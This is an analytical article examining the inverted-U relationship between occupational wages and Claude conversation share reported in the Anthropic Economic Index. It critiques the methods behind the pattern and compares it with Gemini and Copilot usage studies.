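# The Inverted-U Wage Pattern of AI Use in the Anthropic Economic Index

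## What Anthropic measured and what it found

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, tracks the kinds of work people use Claude for. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, February 2025), matched each of a million conversations to the occupation whose work it most resembled, then ranked the occupations by pay. Conversations were most common for occupations in the upper quarter of the wage range, above all computer programming. Few conversations matched the lowest-paid or highest-paid occupations.

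An inverted U is a relationship that rises, peaks and then falls. The term is a later description of this result and does not appear in the paper or in the announcement that Anthropic (2025) published with it.

Handa and colleagues measured the percentage of sampled Claude conversations that match an occupation's tasks, whoever the user was. This conversation share rises and then falls as wages increase. They did not measure the share of programmers or waiters who use AI.

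### A job as a bundle of tasks

Labor economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, only some of which a machine can do. Different occupations can share a task. Anthropic gives the example of visual pattern recognition, which designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists all do. Within a single occupation, AI may be useful for some tasks and useless for others. A later Anthropic study of the labor market gives the example of a teacher, who can have AI grade homework but not run a classroom.

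To count tasks, Handa and colleagues used the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Their copy had 19,530 task statements; the current release has 18,796, along with 1,016 occupation titles. Each statement briefly describes a task in an occupation. For cardiologists, O\*NET's *Task Statements* include advising patients about diet, calculating valve areas from blood-flow measurements, and running exercise electrocardiograms. A chatbot can help with the first, and with the second if someone types in the numbers, but it can't run the electrocardiogram, which requires a patient on a treadmill.

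Most occupations turned out to be mixed in this way. About 36% of them showed Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half, and only 4% in three quarters or more. Physical therapists sat right at the one-quarter mark: Handa and colleagues found conversations that matched their research and patient-education tasks, and none that matched hands-on treatment. (The 36% had grown to about 49% a year later, according to the March report of Anthropic (2026).)

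The team sorted the conversations with Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Claude reads and classifies each conversation, and the researchers see only aggregated results. Clio can classify the same conversation in several ways. The wage result depends on classifying conversations by the task Claude was performing. The team also sorted them into two classes by how the user and Claude divided the work.

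Automation means that Claude does the task with little human input. It made up 43% of conversations, including plain delegation ("format this document") at 27.8% and loops in which the user mostly pastes error messages back to Claude at 14.8%. Augmentation means that Claude works on the task together with the user. It made up 57%, including joint refinement of a draft or a piece of code (31.3%), learning about a subject (23.3%) and having Claude check the user's own work (2.8%). By November 2025, augmentation had fallen to 52% and automation had risen to 45%, as Anthropic (2026) reported in January.

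The automation and augmentation labels describe only what happened in the chat. If someone asks for a finished memo and then spends an hour rewriting it themselves, the conversation counts as automation, so the true share of augmentation may be higher.

### From a conversation to a point on the chart

The wage analysis used one million of the paper's more than four million conversations. They took place from 16 to 23 December 2024 on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the chat website and app. Handa and colleagues left out the Team and Enterprise plans and conversations through Anthropic's programming interface, so the sample is missing work that people did through a company account. They also warn that a single week may not represent longer periods, and this one was the week before Christmas.

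Anthropic first screened conversations by using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to classify whether each one possibly involved an occupational task. The word "possibly" made this a low bar, and a request for a dinner recipe could pass because cooks follow recipes too.

Claude then picked one task for each conversation that passed. The nearly 20,000 task statements were too many for the model to take in at once, so the team had already arranged them in a tree. Software turned each statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and grouped statements with similar numbers into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposed broader headings for each neighborhood, merged the duplicates, and assigned every statement to the heading that fitted it best. The tree had 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and the 19,530 original statements at the bottom.

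For each conversation, Claude chose the best of the 12 top-level headings, then the best heading beneath that one, then a single task statement. Handa and colleagues instructed Claude to name the task that the assistant performed, regardless of the user's profession. In a variant, they let Claude assign up to three tasks to a conversation, and the results were much the same.

A task stayed in the data only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five different accounts. This rule protects privacy and removes some statistical noise. It also sets the rarest uses to zero, and fewer than a fifth of O\*NET's task statements had any recorded use. An occupation that shows almost no use on the wage chart may therefore have had some conversations that didn't meet the cut-off.

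Next the team had to get from tasks to occupations. Where O\*NET attaches a task to more than one occupation, each occupation receives an equal part of that task's conversations. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 conversations survive the cut-off and fall on three tasks:

- Fixing errors in code has 600 conversations, and belongs to programmers, web developers and software testers. Each occupation gets 200.
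- Writing product documentation has 300, and belongs to web developers and technical writers. Each gets 150.
- Editing manuals has 100, and belongs to technical writers alone.

Web developers get 350 conversations, a conversation share of 35%. Technical writers get 250 (25%), and programmers and testers get 200 each (20%). Suppose also that ten conversations were about taking restaurant orders, a task for waiters. Ten is below the cut-off, so waiters get no conversations.

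Web developers come first in this example because the invented catalogue lists them under two popular tasks, although code repair, by far the biggest task, is as much the programmers' work as theirs. The split also doesn't depend on how many people hold each job, so programmers and testers would each still receive 200 even if programmers outnumbered testers ten to one. The height of an occupation's point on the chart thus depends partly on how O\*NET's staff happened to write and assign the task statements.

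The last step was to attach a median wage to each occupation. O\*NET's website displays these wages, but Handa and colleagues found no convenient file to download, so they used figures that a programmer named Kilbourne-Quirk had scraped from the site in 2019. The wages are therefore about five years older than the conversations. This makes the dollar values too low for 2024, but it probably has little effect on the order of occupations, since anesthesiologists out-earned waiters in both years.

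### The peak and the two ends

The figure is a scatter plot with one point for each occupation. The horizontal axis shows annual median wage, and the vertical axis shows conversation share. A vertical line marks the US median wage, which the team put at $60,070 using Census Bureau figures for 2022.

Programmers and software developers, who earn roughly $75,000 to $100,000 a year, have by far the largest conversation shares, at 3% to 6%. If conversations were spread evenly across the roughly one thousand occupations in O\*NET, each would have a share of around 0.1%. Web developers and copywriters are also among the heavy users. Shares are close to zero for waiters and shampooers at the low end of the wage range and for anesthesiologists and obstetricians at the high end. Shampooers earn about $25,000 a year and obstetricians about $200,000. Handa and colleagues attribute the low shares to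 the physical nature of such work, the limits of current AI, or both.

The paper describes the inverted U in words and reports no statistical test of it. It therefore doesn't estimate where the curve turns, or how certain it is that the curve would still turn without the software jobs. There is reason to doubt that it would, since most of the upper-quartile occupations with heavy AI use are software jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of all conversations but only 3.4% of US workers. A cluster of related, high-use jobs in one part of the wage range is enough to make a plot look like an inverted U, even if use varies little with pay among all other jobs.

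The team also redrew the plot using a second method. They took about 2.8 million conversations from 28 November to 18 December 2024, without applying the occupational screen, had Clio group similar conversations into clusters, and matched whole clusters to tasks. Under both methods, use was highest for occupations with median salaries between $50,000 and $125,000. This gives some support to the inverted-U pattern, but the range is much wider than "the upper quartile" and begins below the national median marked on the team's chart.

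### The same shape by years of preparation

Besides pay, occupations can be ranked by Job Zone, which O\*NET assigns according to the education, experience and training they require. Zone 1 includes dishwashers and baristas, Zone 2 includes security guards and bank tellers, and Zone 3 includes electricians and barbers. Zone 4 occupations, such as sales manager and database administrator, typically require a four-year degree. Zone 5 includes pharmacists, lawyers and biologists.

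Handa and colleagues computed a representation ratio for each zone by dividing its share of conversations by its share of listed occupations. This baseline counts each occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. A ratio above 1 means that the zone is over-represented in the conversations.

| Job Zone | Preparation required | Share of conversations (%) | Share of occupations (%) | Representation ratio |
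|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Some | 9.40 | 12.06 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Medium | 16.50 | 17.63 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Considerable | 54.45 | 36.33 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Extensive | 19.43 | 33.41 | 0.58 |

The ratio climbs steadily through Zone 4 and then drops by more than half. These are the paper's clearest figures for the pattern, and no single occupation stands out as it does in the scatter plot, though software jobs still add to the Zone 4 total. Zone 5 drew more conversations than Zone 3 (19% against 17%), but its ratio is lower because it accounts for a third of the occupations in the baseline.

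Anyone who wants to reproduce the table will need a copy of the O\*NET database from before February 2026. That month, according to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the database switched from five job zones to the four set out in *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition* (Rivkin and Gregory, 2025).

### How far the labels can be trusted

The result depends on how well Claude sorted the conversations. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of them by hand and judged the top-level heading acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the middle heading in 91.3%, and the final task statement in 86%. For privacy reasons, the team could open only conversations on which users had sent feedback, so the sample was not random. They acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use.

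Many of the errors may be harmless for the wage plot. O\*NET contains several near-duplicates, such as two separate statements about finding the source of a fault in a computer system, and confusing them moves a conversation from one computing job to another with similar pay. The comparison with the cluster method also suggests that errors matter less for occupations than for tasks. The two methods agreed only weakly on single tasks, with a correlation as low as 0.47, but the lowest correlation was 0.70 for occupations and 0.95 for broad occupational categories. Because the wage plot uses occupations, its points are less reliable than the category totals but more reliable than the task counts.

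Programmers might also have inflated their count by opening a new conversation for every bug. The team recounted by user account instead of by conversation, and the shares of the broad occupational categories barely changed.

In the remaining check, Clio classified about 23% of the conversations that passed the screen as unrelated to work, and between 5% and 10% as coursework. Handa and colleagues kept them because most still matched some occupation's tasks. For example, people planning their own meals or holidays are doing tasks that dietitians and travel agents do.

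Assigning conversations to occupations by task is defensible in a study of tasks, but it affects how the wage axis should be read. Anthropic never observed any user's job or income. If a student or a waiter asks Claude to repair a script, the conversation counts towards programmers and other occupations that share the task, at those occupations' median wages. The waiter's request does not change the data point for waiters. The horizontal axis therefore shows the pay of people who normally do a task, and the users may have earned much more or much less.

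## Why use appears low at both ends of the wage scale

An occupation can have a low conversation share because Claude can't help with its tasks, because rules, costs or missing software keep people from using Claude where it could help, or because the counting method understates how much people use it. The evidence suggests that the reasons differ between waiters and anesthesiologists. The tasks explain most of the low use at the bottom of the wage scale, while the counting method explains much of the apparent fall at the top.

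### Tasks that a text model can't do

Claude.ai could only produce text, so it couldn't carry plates for a waiter or put a patient to sleep for an anesthesiologist. Handa and colleagues classified 500,000 conversations from January 2025 by the occupational skills that Claude showed in them, using O\*NET's list of 35. Installation, equipment maintenance and repair were the rarest, while critical thinking, reading comprehension, programming and writing were among the most common. These results are limited evidence that people in physical jobs use Claude less, because a text model can't show the skill of installing a boiler even if many plumbers consult it.

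Ratings that don't depend on usage data are more informative. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that need a lot of in-person interaction score 0. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks, roughly the share of its work that a language model could speed up substantially.

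At the low end, these ratings fit the conversations well. Human raters gave Job Zone 1 occupations an average exposure of 0.06 and Zone 2 occupations 0.16, against 0.47 in Zone 4. Eloundou and colleagues also list 34 occupations in which neither the humans nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks, among them dishwashers, short-order cooks, cafeteria attendants and roofers' helpers. If a chatbot can't speed up any of a dishwasher's tasks, that is enough to explain why so few conversations match them. Anthropic later found that tasks with a score of 0 accounted for just 3% of Claude use, so people rarely used it for tasks the raters thought infeasible.

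The high end is different because task fit alone can't account for the drop in use. Average exposure falls only about 9% from Zone 4 to Zone 5, from 0.47 to 0.43. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that two exposure measures, one of them based on simulations, rise through Zone 4 and then level off or decline. So there is some reason to expect a dip among the occupations that need the most preparation, but the representation ratio in the Claude data falls 61%, from 1.50 to 0.58.

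Zone 5 is a mixed group. O\*NET's *Browse by Job Zone* puts anesthesiologists alongside animal scientists, whom the human raters placed among the most exposed workers, with a score of 78%. For occupations that require an internship or residency, the human raters estimated that a chatbot alone could speed up only 16% of tasks, and GPT-4's estimate was 6%. With additional software, such as a tool that searches an organization's own records, the estimates rose to 55% and 71%. Physical work can explain why doctors don't use Claude in the operating theater, but they also have a lot of desk work that a better-connected system could speed up.

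Other highly paid people, such as executives and lawyers, mostly talk, read and write rather than work with their hands. AI still can't do some of this work, such as representing a client in court, and Handa and colleagues found little sign of negotiation in the conversations. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks partly on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down, and found that it increases with wages, which could limit AI use in the highest-paid jobs. But management is among the most exposed fields on Schaal's full index, so tacit knowledge doesn't seem to outweigh the other factors that make managers' work suitable for AI.

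### Tasks that people could use AI for, but don't

The O\*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has the full score of 1 in Eloundou and colleagues' data, meaning that a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes. Anthropic agrees that a model could speed up the task, but has not observed Claude doing it. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human verification can slow AI adoption for such tasks. Handa and colleagues also cite implementation costs, organizational readiness and access to sensitive information.

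The example makes barriers a plausible explanation, though the rating behind it is debatable. A chatbot can draft the message to the pharmacy, but it can't authorize anything unless someone connects it to the prescribing system and lets it act. Eloundou and colleagues' instructions to raters include a similar task, allergists prescribing medication, and give it only half a point because a person must make the final decision. The example also doesn't show that barriers get worse as pay rises, since a clinic's privacy rules apply to the receptionist as well as the surgeon.

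Handa and colleagues argue for barriers at the high end mainly by comparing their results with earlier forecasts. Michael Webb's 2019 paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, matched the text of patents with job descriptions and predicted that exposure to AI would be highest around the 90th wage percentile. Handa and colleagues instead found that use peaked in mid-to-high-wage occupations. They suggest that cost, regulation and readiness may be holding back adoption in the best-paid sectors.

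The two results may not disagree by much. The upper quartile starts at the 75th percentile, so a peak "in the upper quartile" could be exactly where Webb put it, at the 90th. The dollar figures allow a rough check. In Eloundou and colleagues' data on 749 occupations, the top quarter starts at an average salary of about $84,000. If the logarithms of salaries follow a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about $109,000, and the $75,000 to $100,000 that programmers and developers earn corresponds to roughly the 68th to the 86th percentile. Those salaries are somewhat below Webb's peak, but the broader range of $50,000 to $125,000, which Handa and colleagues found with both of their methods, includes it. Webb's curve also peaks before the top, so lower use among the very best paid fits his forecast.

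Webb also based his forecast on patents for AI in general, not chatbots. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares six exposure models, calls his estimates anomalous because they show high exposure in physical jobs. A gap between his forecast and the use seen in Claude conversations could therefore come from the difference between the technologies, even if there were no barrier to adoption.

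The comparison for healthcare has a similar problem. Eloundou and colleagues rated hospitals as a highly exposed industry, and Handa and colleagues note that they don't yet see high use in healthcare in their data. But the Claude data are sorted by task, not by employer. When a hospital's billing clerks and programmers ask for help with billing or code, their requests count towards office and computing occupations. Hospitals could therefore be using Claude heavily without much of that use appearing under healthcare. Eloundou and colleagues also didn't predict when adoption would happen, so low use two years later doesn't contradict them.

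Barriers to adoption matter less at the low end, because raters found few tasks there that AI could speed up. But Eloundou and colleagues also found numerous low-wage occupations with high exposure. Anthropic increasingly sees the main tasks of customer service representatives, for example, a Zone 2 occupation, in first-party API traffic, where businesses build Claude into their own software. Handa and colleagues excluded that traffic, so companies may well have adopted AI for these tasks even though the chat data would show little use.

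Barriers to AI use surely exist, but the case that they lower use in the highest-paid occupations depends on how much of the drop remains after accounting for how well AI suits the tasks. That amount varies with the denominator used to measure AI use.

### Dividing by workers instead of occupations

The wage chart gives each occupation one point and doesn't adjust its height for the number of workers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000,000 accountants and 20,000 surgeons, and that each accountant and each surgeon has ten relevant conversations with AI a month. The accountants' point will be 50 times higher, although use per person is the same. Highly specialized, highly paid occupations with few workers therefore tend to appear near the bottom of the chart, even if those workers use AI constantly.

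Job Zone 5's ratio of 0.58 comes from dividing its 19.43% share of conversations by a baseline of 33.41% of occupations, but that baseline is hard to reproduce. O\*NET's *Job Zones* now rates 923 occupations, and *Job Zone Five*, a page on the unofficial site Singulariki, lists 154 of them in Zone 5, which is about 17%, or half the paper's figure. O\*NET revises its lists, but probably not enough to halve a zone's share in so short a time. With a baseline of 17%, the ratio would be about 1.2, and Zone 5 would be over-represented.

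The baseline for comparing use per worker should be Zone 5's share of US employment. Eloundou and colleagues report 21.2 million workers in Zone 5, but their five zones add up to 203 million, which is too many. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) matched 129.6 million jobs in the same May 2021 government survey and put them at 92% of the national total, which implies about 141 million. The excess probably comes from double counting. O\*NET splits some occupations into specialties, but the government publishes one employment figure for the whole occupation, so attaching that figure to every specialty counts the same people several times.

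If the double counting is spread evenly over the zones, Zone 5 has 10.5% of workers. If none of it is in Zone 5, the zone has 21.2 million of 141 million workers, or 15%. As a rough check, Bureau of Labor Statistics education figures show that about 17% of workers have a master's degree or higher, and some of them hold jobs that don't require one. Zone 5's ratio per worker is 1.86 with the lower share and 1.29 with the higher one, so in both cases the zone changes from clearly under-represented to clearly over-represented.

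The table repeats the calculation for all five zones, assuming even double counting. The last column gives the human raters' average exposure.

| Job Zone | Share of workers (%) | Ratio on Handa and colleagues' baseline | Ratio per worker | Theoretical exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
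| 5 | 10.5 | 0.58 | 1.86 | 0.43 |

AI use falls 61% from Zone 4 to Zone 5, but use per worker falls only 4%. This is smaller than the 9% fall in theoretical exposure, so at the zone level there is no shortfall in use relative to exposure for regulation or cost to explain. Uneven double counting could change this result, but it would have to be about two and a half times as heavy in Zone 4 as in Zone 5 to restore the 61% drop.

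At the low end, the correction works in the opposite direction. It sharply lowers the ratios for Zones 1 and 2, which contain few occupations but many workers. The paper's baseline therefore can't explain why use looks low there, and if anything made it look higher than it is.

These ratios compare conversations with workers, so they don't show how many Zone 5 workers use AI. The conversations come from users worldwide, but the worker counts cover only the United States. Some users are students, and their coursework questions may be matched to the tasks of university teachers, who are in Zone 5. In the extreme case where coursework made up 10% of conversations, Handa and colleagues' upper estimate, and all of it fell into Zone 5, excluding it would lower the ratio from 1.86 to about 0.9.

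Zone 5 also differs from the top of the wage scale. Its median pay in Eloundou and colleagues' table is about $82,000, less than $5,000 above Zone 4's. The recalculation removes most of the dip that appears when occupations are grouped by years of preparation, but it doesn't show whether use per worker is low among obstetricians at $200,000. Finding out would require dividing each occupation's conversation share by its number of workers and redrawing the wage chart.

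Conversations also vary in size. In 2026 data on work-related use, Anthropic sorted conversations into thirds by the median wage of the matched occupation. A typical conversation in the top third used about twice as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, as one in the bottom third. Counting tokens instead of conversations would therefore give more weight to high-wage work overall, but not to every high-wage occupation. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

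### Managers who ask about something else

Dividing by workers corrects for the size of an occupation, but Claude's labels still describe the task rather than the person doing it. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with about 7% of US employment, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

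Managers are over-represented by a factor of more than three when people are counted, but management is under-represented, with a ratio of about 0.6, when tasks are counted. Anthropic takes this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than management, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. As a result, management appears on the wage chart as a well-paid field that uses little AI, while a manager's database queries add to the usage plotted for a technical occupation.

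The survey isn't representative. It reached only people who already use Claude, and it left out infrequent users. Its respondents came from several countries, while the employment shares are American. People who run a two-person company may also call themselves managers. Even so, managers were over-represented threefold in the survey, and the bias would have to be large for them to be under-represented in reality, as the task labels suggest.

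The low end has no comparable mismatch between the survey and the sessions. Transport, food preparation and construction workers are scarce among the respondents, and their tasks are scarce in the sessions. If waiters were using Claude for tasks other than waiting tables, they should have appeared in the survey.

### What a test of the curve would need

Showing an inverted U requires a positive slope among low-wage occupations and a negative slope among high-wage ones, with the turning point well inside the range of wages. The common method of fitting a curve and checking for a negative squared wage term isn't enough, because a curve that rises and then flattens also has a negative squared term. Both slopes should remain when software jobs are excluded, and the per-worker figures are a good reason to repeat the test with employment taken into account.

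Nobody appears to have published such a test on the Claude data. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, combined public data on AI use with federal employment data and found that AI is a small but statistically significant positive predictor of wages. That overall relationship could hold whether or not the curve turns down at the top. Schaal also found that exposure increases with wages, but his index rates how automatable tasks are, so it can't test a pattern in actual use.

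The rising half of the pattern is probably real. Use per worker increases steeply from Zone 1 to Zone 4, and so does theoretical exposure, which raters assigned without seeing any conversations. The falling half is much less certain, mainly because of the software jobs.

If all the computing conversations, 37.2% of the total, belonged to Zone 4, removing them would leave the zone with about 17% of the original total. Its ratio to the paper's baseline would drop from 1.50 to about 0.47, below Zone 5's 0.58. This overstates the effect, because some computing jobs belong to other zones and a full calculation would also remove the software occupations from the baseline. Other researchers can calculate the true figure from the data Anthropic has released.

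## Whether the pattern holds in later and independent data

None of the main reports that Anthropic published between September 2025 and June 2026 updates the wage chart, so the inverted U is still based on conversations from late 2024. The later reports include wage results, but none that can show where on the wage scale conversations are most common. Google and Microsoft have studied the use of their own chatbots, and their results support the rising half of the curve better than the falling half.

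A new chart would probably show a similar broad order of occupations, but many individual points would have moved. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared five releases of Anthropic's occupational data from December 2024 to February 2026. The first and last rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking.

### What the later index reports add on wages

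In September 2025 Anthropic began to report business use through the first-party API separately from use of Claude.ai. According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical occupations account for 52% of API conversations and 32% of those on Claude.ai, so business traffic leans even more towards one well-paid field. Part of the difference arises because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a job into many small API calls, each of which gets its own task label.

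The January 2026 report introduced estimates of the education a conversation requires and of whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic found that people tend to bring Claude tasks that require higher education, which fits the rising half of the curve. The success estimates are Claude's own assessments, and they don't measure how many conversations there were at each wage. In later data, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same narrowly defined tasks.

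In its March report, Anthropic (2026) estimated average task value, the mean hourly wage of the US workers who normally do the tasks seen in Claude conversations. By February 2026, it had fallen from $49.3 to $47.9 on Claude.ai but risen on the API. Both Claude.ai figures are well above the US average. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports mean annual pay of $68,354 across the occupations it covers, or about $33 an hour over 2,080 working hours.

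Anthropic attributes the fall to a normal adoption curve, in which early users favored high-value work such as coding and later ones bring a wider range of requests. Questions about sports results and the weather became more common, while coding moved to the API. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier.

This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that lower-paid workers have started using Claude for their jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. That leaves about 46% for work in both months. Personal questions can also be matched to occupations' tasks, so a change in the share of personal use can move the average.

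### Why these results can't reveal a hump

An average compresses the whole wage scale into one number, and very different curves can produce the same number. In this invented example, all conversations fall on tasks that pay $20, $50 or $80 an hour:

| Hourly wage | Inverted U (% of conversations) | Steady rise (%) | U shape (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| $50 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| $80 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
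| Average task value | $56 | $56 | $56 |

An average of $47.9 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the inverted U. Neither does a fall in the average, since it could come from fewer conversations at the top of the wage range, more at the bottom, or a shift within the middle.

Anthropic's results on model choice have a different limitation. In February 2026 Opus was its most capable class of models and cost more per token on the API. For every additional $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API. On Claude.ai, people used Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks.

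Anthropic concludes that people save the strongest model for their most valuable work, though it also suggests that technical users may be quicker to notice the difference between models. The figure is a share within each occupation, so an occupation with ten conversations, five of them on Opus, scores higher than one with 10,000 conversations, 4,000 of them on Opus.

The same limitation applies to the June report's finding that the top wage third used 2.07 times as many tokens as the bottom third. Users in the top third took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn, which together account for almost the full ratio. Anthropic attributes about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens to the type of output, since building an app takes far more text than explaining something.

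Anthropic weighted those thirds by conversations, so each contains roughly the same number. The comparison therefore can't show how conversation share varies with wage, as a wage curve would. Anthropic also weighted the wage quarters by conversations when it found that work requests shift towards higher-paid occupations at night and on weekends. That shift remained when it excluded computing jobs, so the link between Claude use and well-paid work isn't only due to programmers. But the shift is a change between times of the day and week, so it provides little evidence about the overall level of use at any wage.

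### Gemini use per worker

Google's study comes closest to the calculation that the Claude chart lacks. Iscenko and colleagues sampled about 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from 6 to 19 April 2026, across the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and unpaid use of the Gemini API. They separated work from non-work requests and matched only the work requests to O\*NET tasks, so a request for a dinner recipe shouldn't count as a cook's work, as it could in the Claude sample.

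They then divided each occupation's US conversations by the number of people employed in it. Occupations with 1% higher median pay had 2.68% more conversations per worker, or 1.86% more after they controlled for the share of workers with a bachelor's degree. Taken literally, the first figure means that an occupation with twice the median pay has about 6.4 times as many conversations per worker.

This is good evidence for the rising half of the curve but weak evidence about the top. Iscenko and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of pay and use, which can't show a rise followed by a fall. They also weighted each occupation by its number of workers, so small groups of surgeons barely affect the result. The line predicts that an obstetrician earning $200,000 has about 12 times as many work conversations with AI as someone earning $80,000, which is hard to believe because obstetricians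 spend much of their week in clinics and delivery rooms. Use per worker probably levels off or falls somewhere before the top of the pay range, but the fitted line can't show where.

Missing occupations add to the uncertainty. Google's privacy rules remove uses with too few users, and the wage analysis covers only the occupations that remain. Fast-food cooks and food preparation workers are missing, which probably makes the slope too shallow at the low end. Some small, highly paid occupations may be missing too.

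The Gemini result is compatible with the Claude chart, which doesn't adjust for the number of workers in an occupation. It also fits the earlier recalculation by Job Zone, in which use per worker hardly fell between Zones 4 and 5.

Iscenko and colleagues describe high-earning workers as the heaviest adopters, but their data don't establish this. Like Anthropic, they inferred occupation from the conversation and didn't observe anyone's pay. If managers use Gemini for something other than management, as they appear to do with Claude, the same mismatch affects Google's figures.

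They also scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialized the words in its O\*NET description are. Relative to the number of such tasks in O\*NET, Gemini use was most concentrated in cognitive tasks from the lowest quarter of the expertise scale, such as rewriting news reports in another language or drafting product specifications. People in well-paid occupations may be giving AI the simpler parts of their work and keeping the most specialized for themselves. If so, use could rise with an occupation's pay but remain low for the tasks that justify the highest salaries.

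### What Copilot conversations show about the two ends

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, to assess how useful AI could be to each occupation. The conversations took place from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half came from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

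They didn't assign a conversation to a single occupation's task. They matched it to every relevant item in O\*NET's list of 332 work activities, which many occupations share. They did this once for what the user wanted to accomplish and once for what the AI did. An occupation's AI applicability score then depends on

- whether each of its activities makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use
- how often Copilot completes the activity
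- how often Copilot can handle at least a moderate part of it
- how important the activity is to the occupation.

Across occupations, weighted by employment, the score's correlation with wages was only 0.13, so a straight-line relationship with wages accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that this weak correlation challenges the idea that AI is relevant only to highly paid office work.

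It doesn't count against an inverted U. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it is close to zero when a curve is flat and also when the curve rises and falls by similar amounts. The score also ignores most differences in popularity, because an activity that makes up 5% of use passes the 0.05% threshold just as one at 0.06% does. The averages for groups of occupations are more informative:

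| Occupational group | AI applicability score |
|---|---|
| Retail sales workers | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Food and beverage serving workers | 0.20 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Doctors and others who diagnose or treat patients | 0.13 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |
| Construction trades workers | 0.07 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

Top executives and doctors score well below computer occupations. This is the best independent sign of a drop at the top of the wage range. The small size of some elite professions can't explain it, because an occupation's score doesn't depend on how many people work in it.

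The pattern is less clear among low-wage occupations. Construction workers and home health aides score close to zero, as the Claude data would suggest, but retail workers score as high as programmers. This is probably because occupations get credit for general activities in any conversation where they occur. When a shopper asks Copilot about a product, the chatbot does something that sales assistants do, which can raise their score even if no sales assistant has ever used it. The score is therefore closer to theoretical exposure than to conversation share. It is also based on 2024 models.

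*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer Microsoft study, examines how people with work accounts used M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, mostly in February 2026. It estimates that 82% to 89% of this use was for work. Its main findings are about types of work, above all writing and looking up information, rather than pay. But the researchers could group some of the data by users' job titles, which Handa and colleagues couldn't do. Matching wages to those titles would show whether highly paid people use little AI or mostly use it for tasks that belong to other occupations.

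### Who the platforms reach

A chatbot's users aren't representative of the workforce. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of US employment but 0.7% of the Claude conversations that Yin and Ogut analyzed. Across 22 broad occupational groups, the highest ratio of conversation share to employment share was 72 times the lowest. Yin and Ogut argue that such data mix how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks with how many people from that occupation happen to use the product.

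To see how much the second matters, they rebuilt Anthropic's observed exposure measure with conversation data from different sources and kept the rest of their analysis the same. The estimated link between exposure and employment varied by a factor of 1.9 across ten versions. The estimates from Claude.ai data and from Anthropic's API data had opposite signs, although the API estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero. If the choice of product can change an employment estimate this much, it could also change the shape of a wage curve.

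Yin and Ogut then reweighted the exposure measure to match US employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. This suggests that the true peak lies lower on the wage scale, though part of the change reflects the size of those occupations. The same correction can't fix the original wage chart, because dividing an occupation's conversation share by the ratio of that share to its employment share leaves only the employment share. The resulting curve would show only how many people work at each wage.

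Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask workers directly and include people who don't use AI. One is the Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Counts and colleagues cite its estimate that 23% of US workers used AI for work at least weekly in 2024. When Yin and Ogut compared the survey with data from Claude and Copilot, workers in occupations that were over-represented on the platforms also tended to report more AI use at work, though the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.39.

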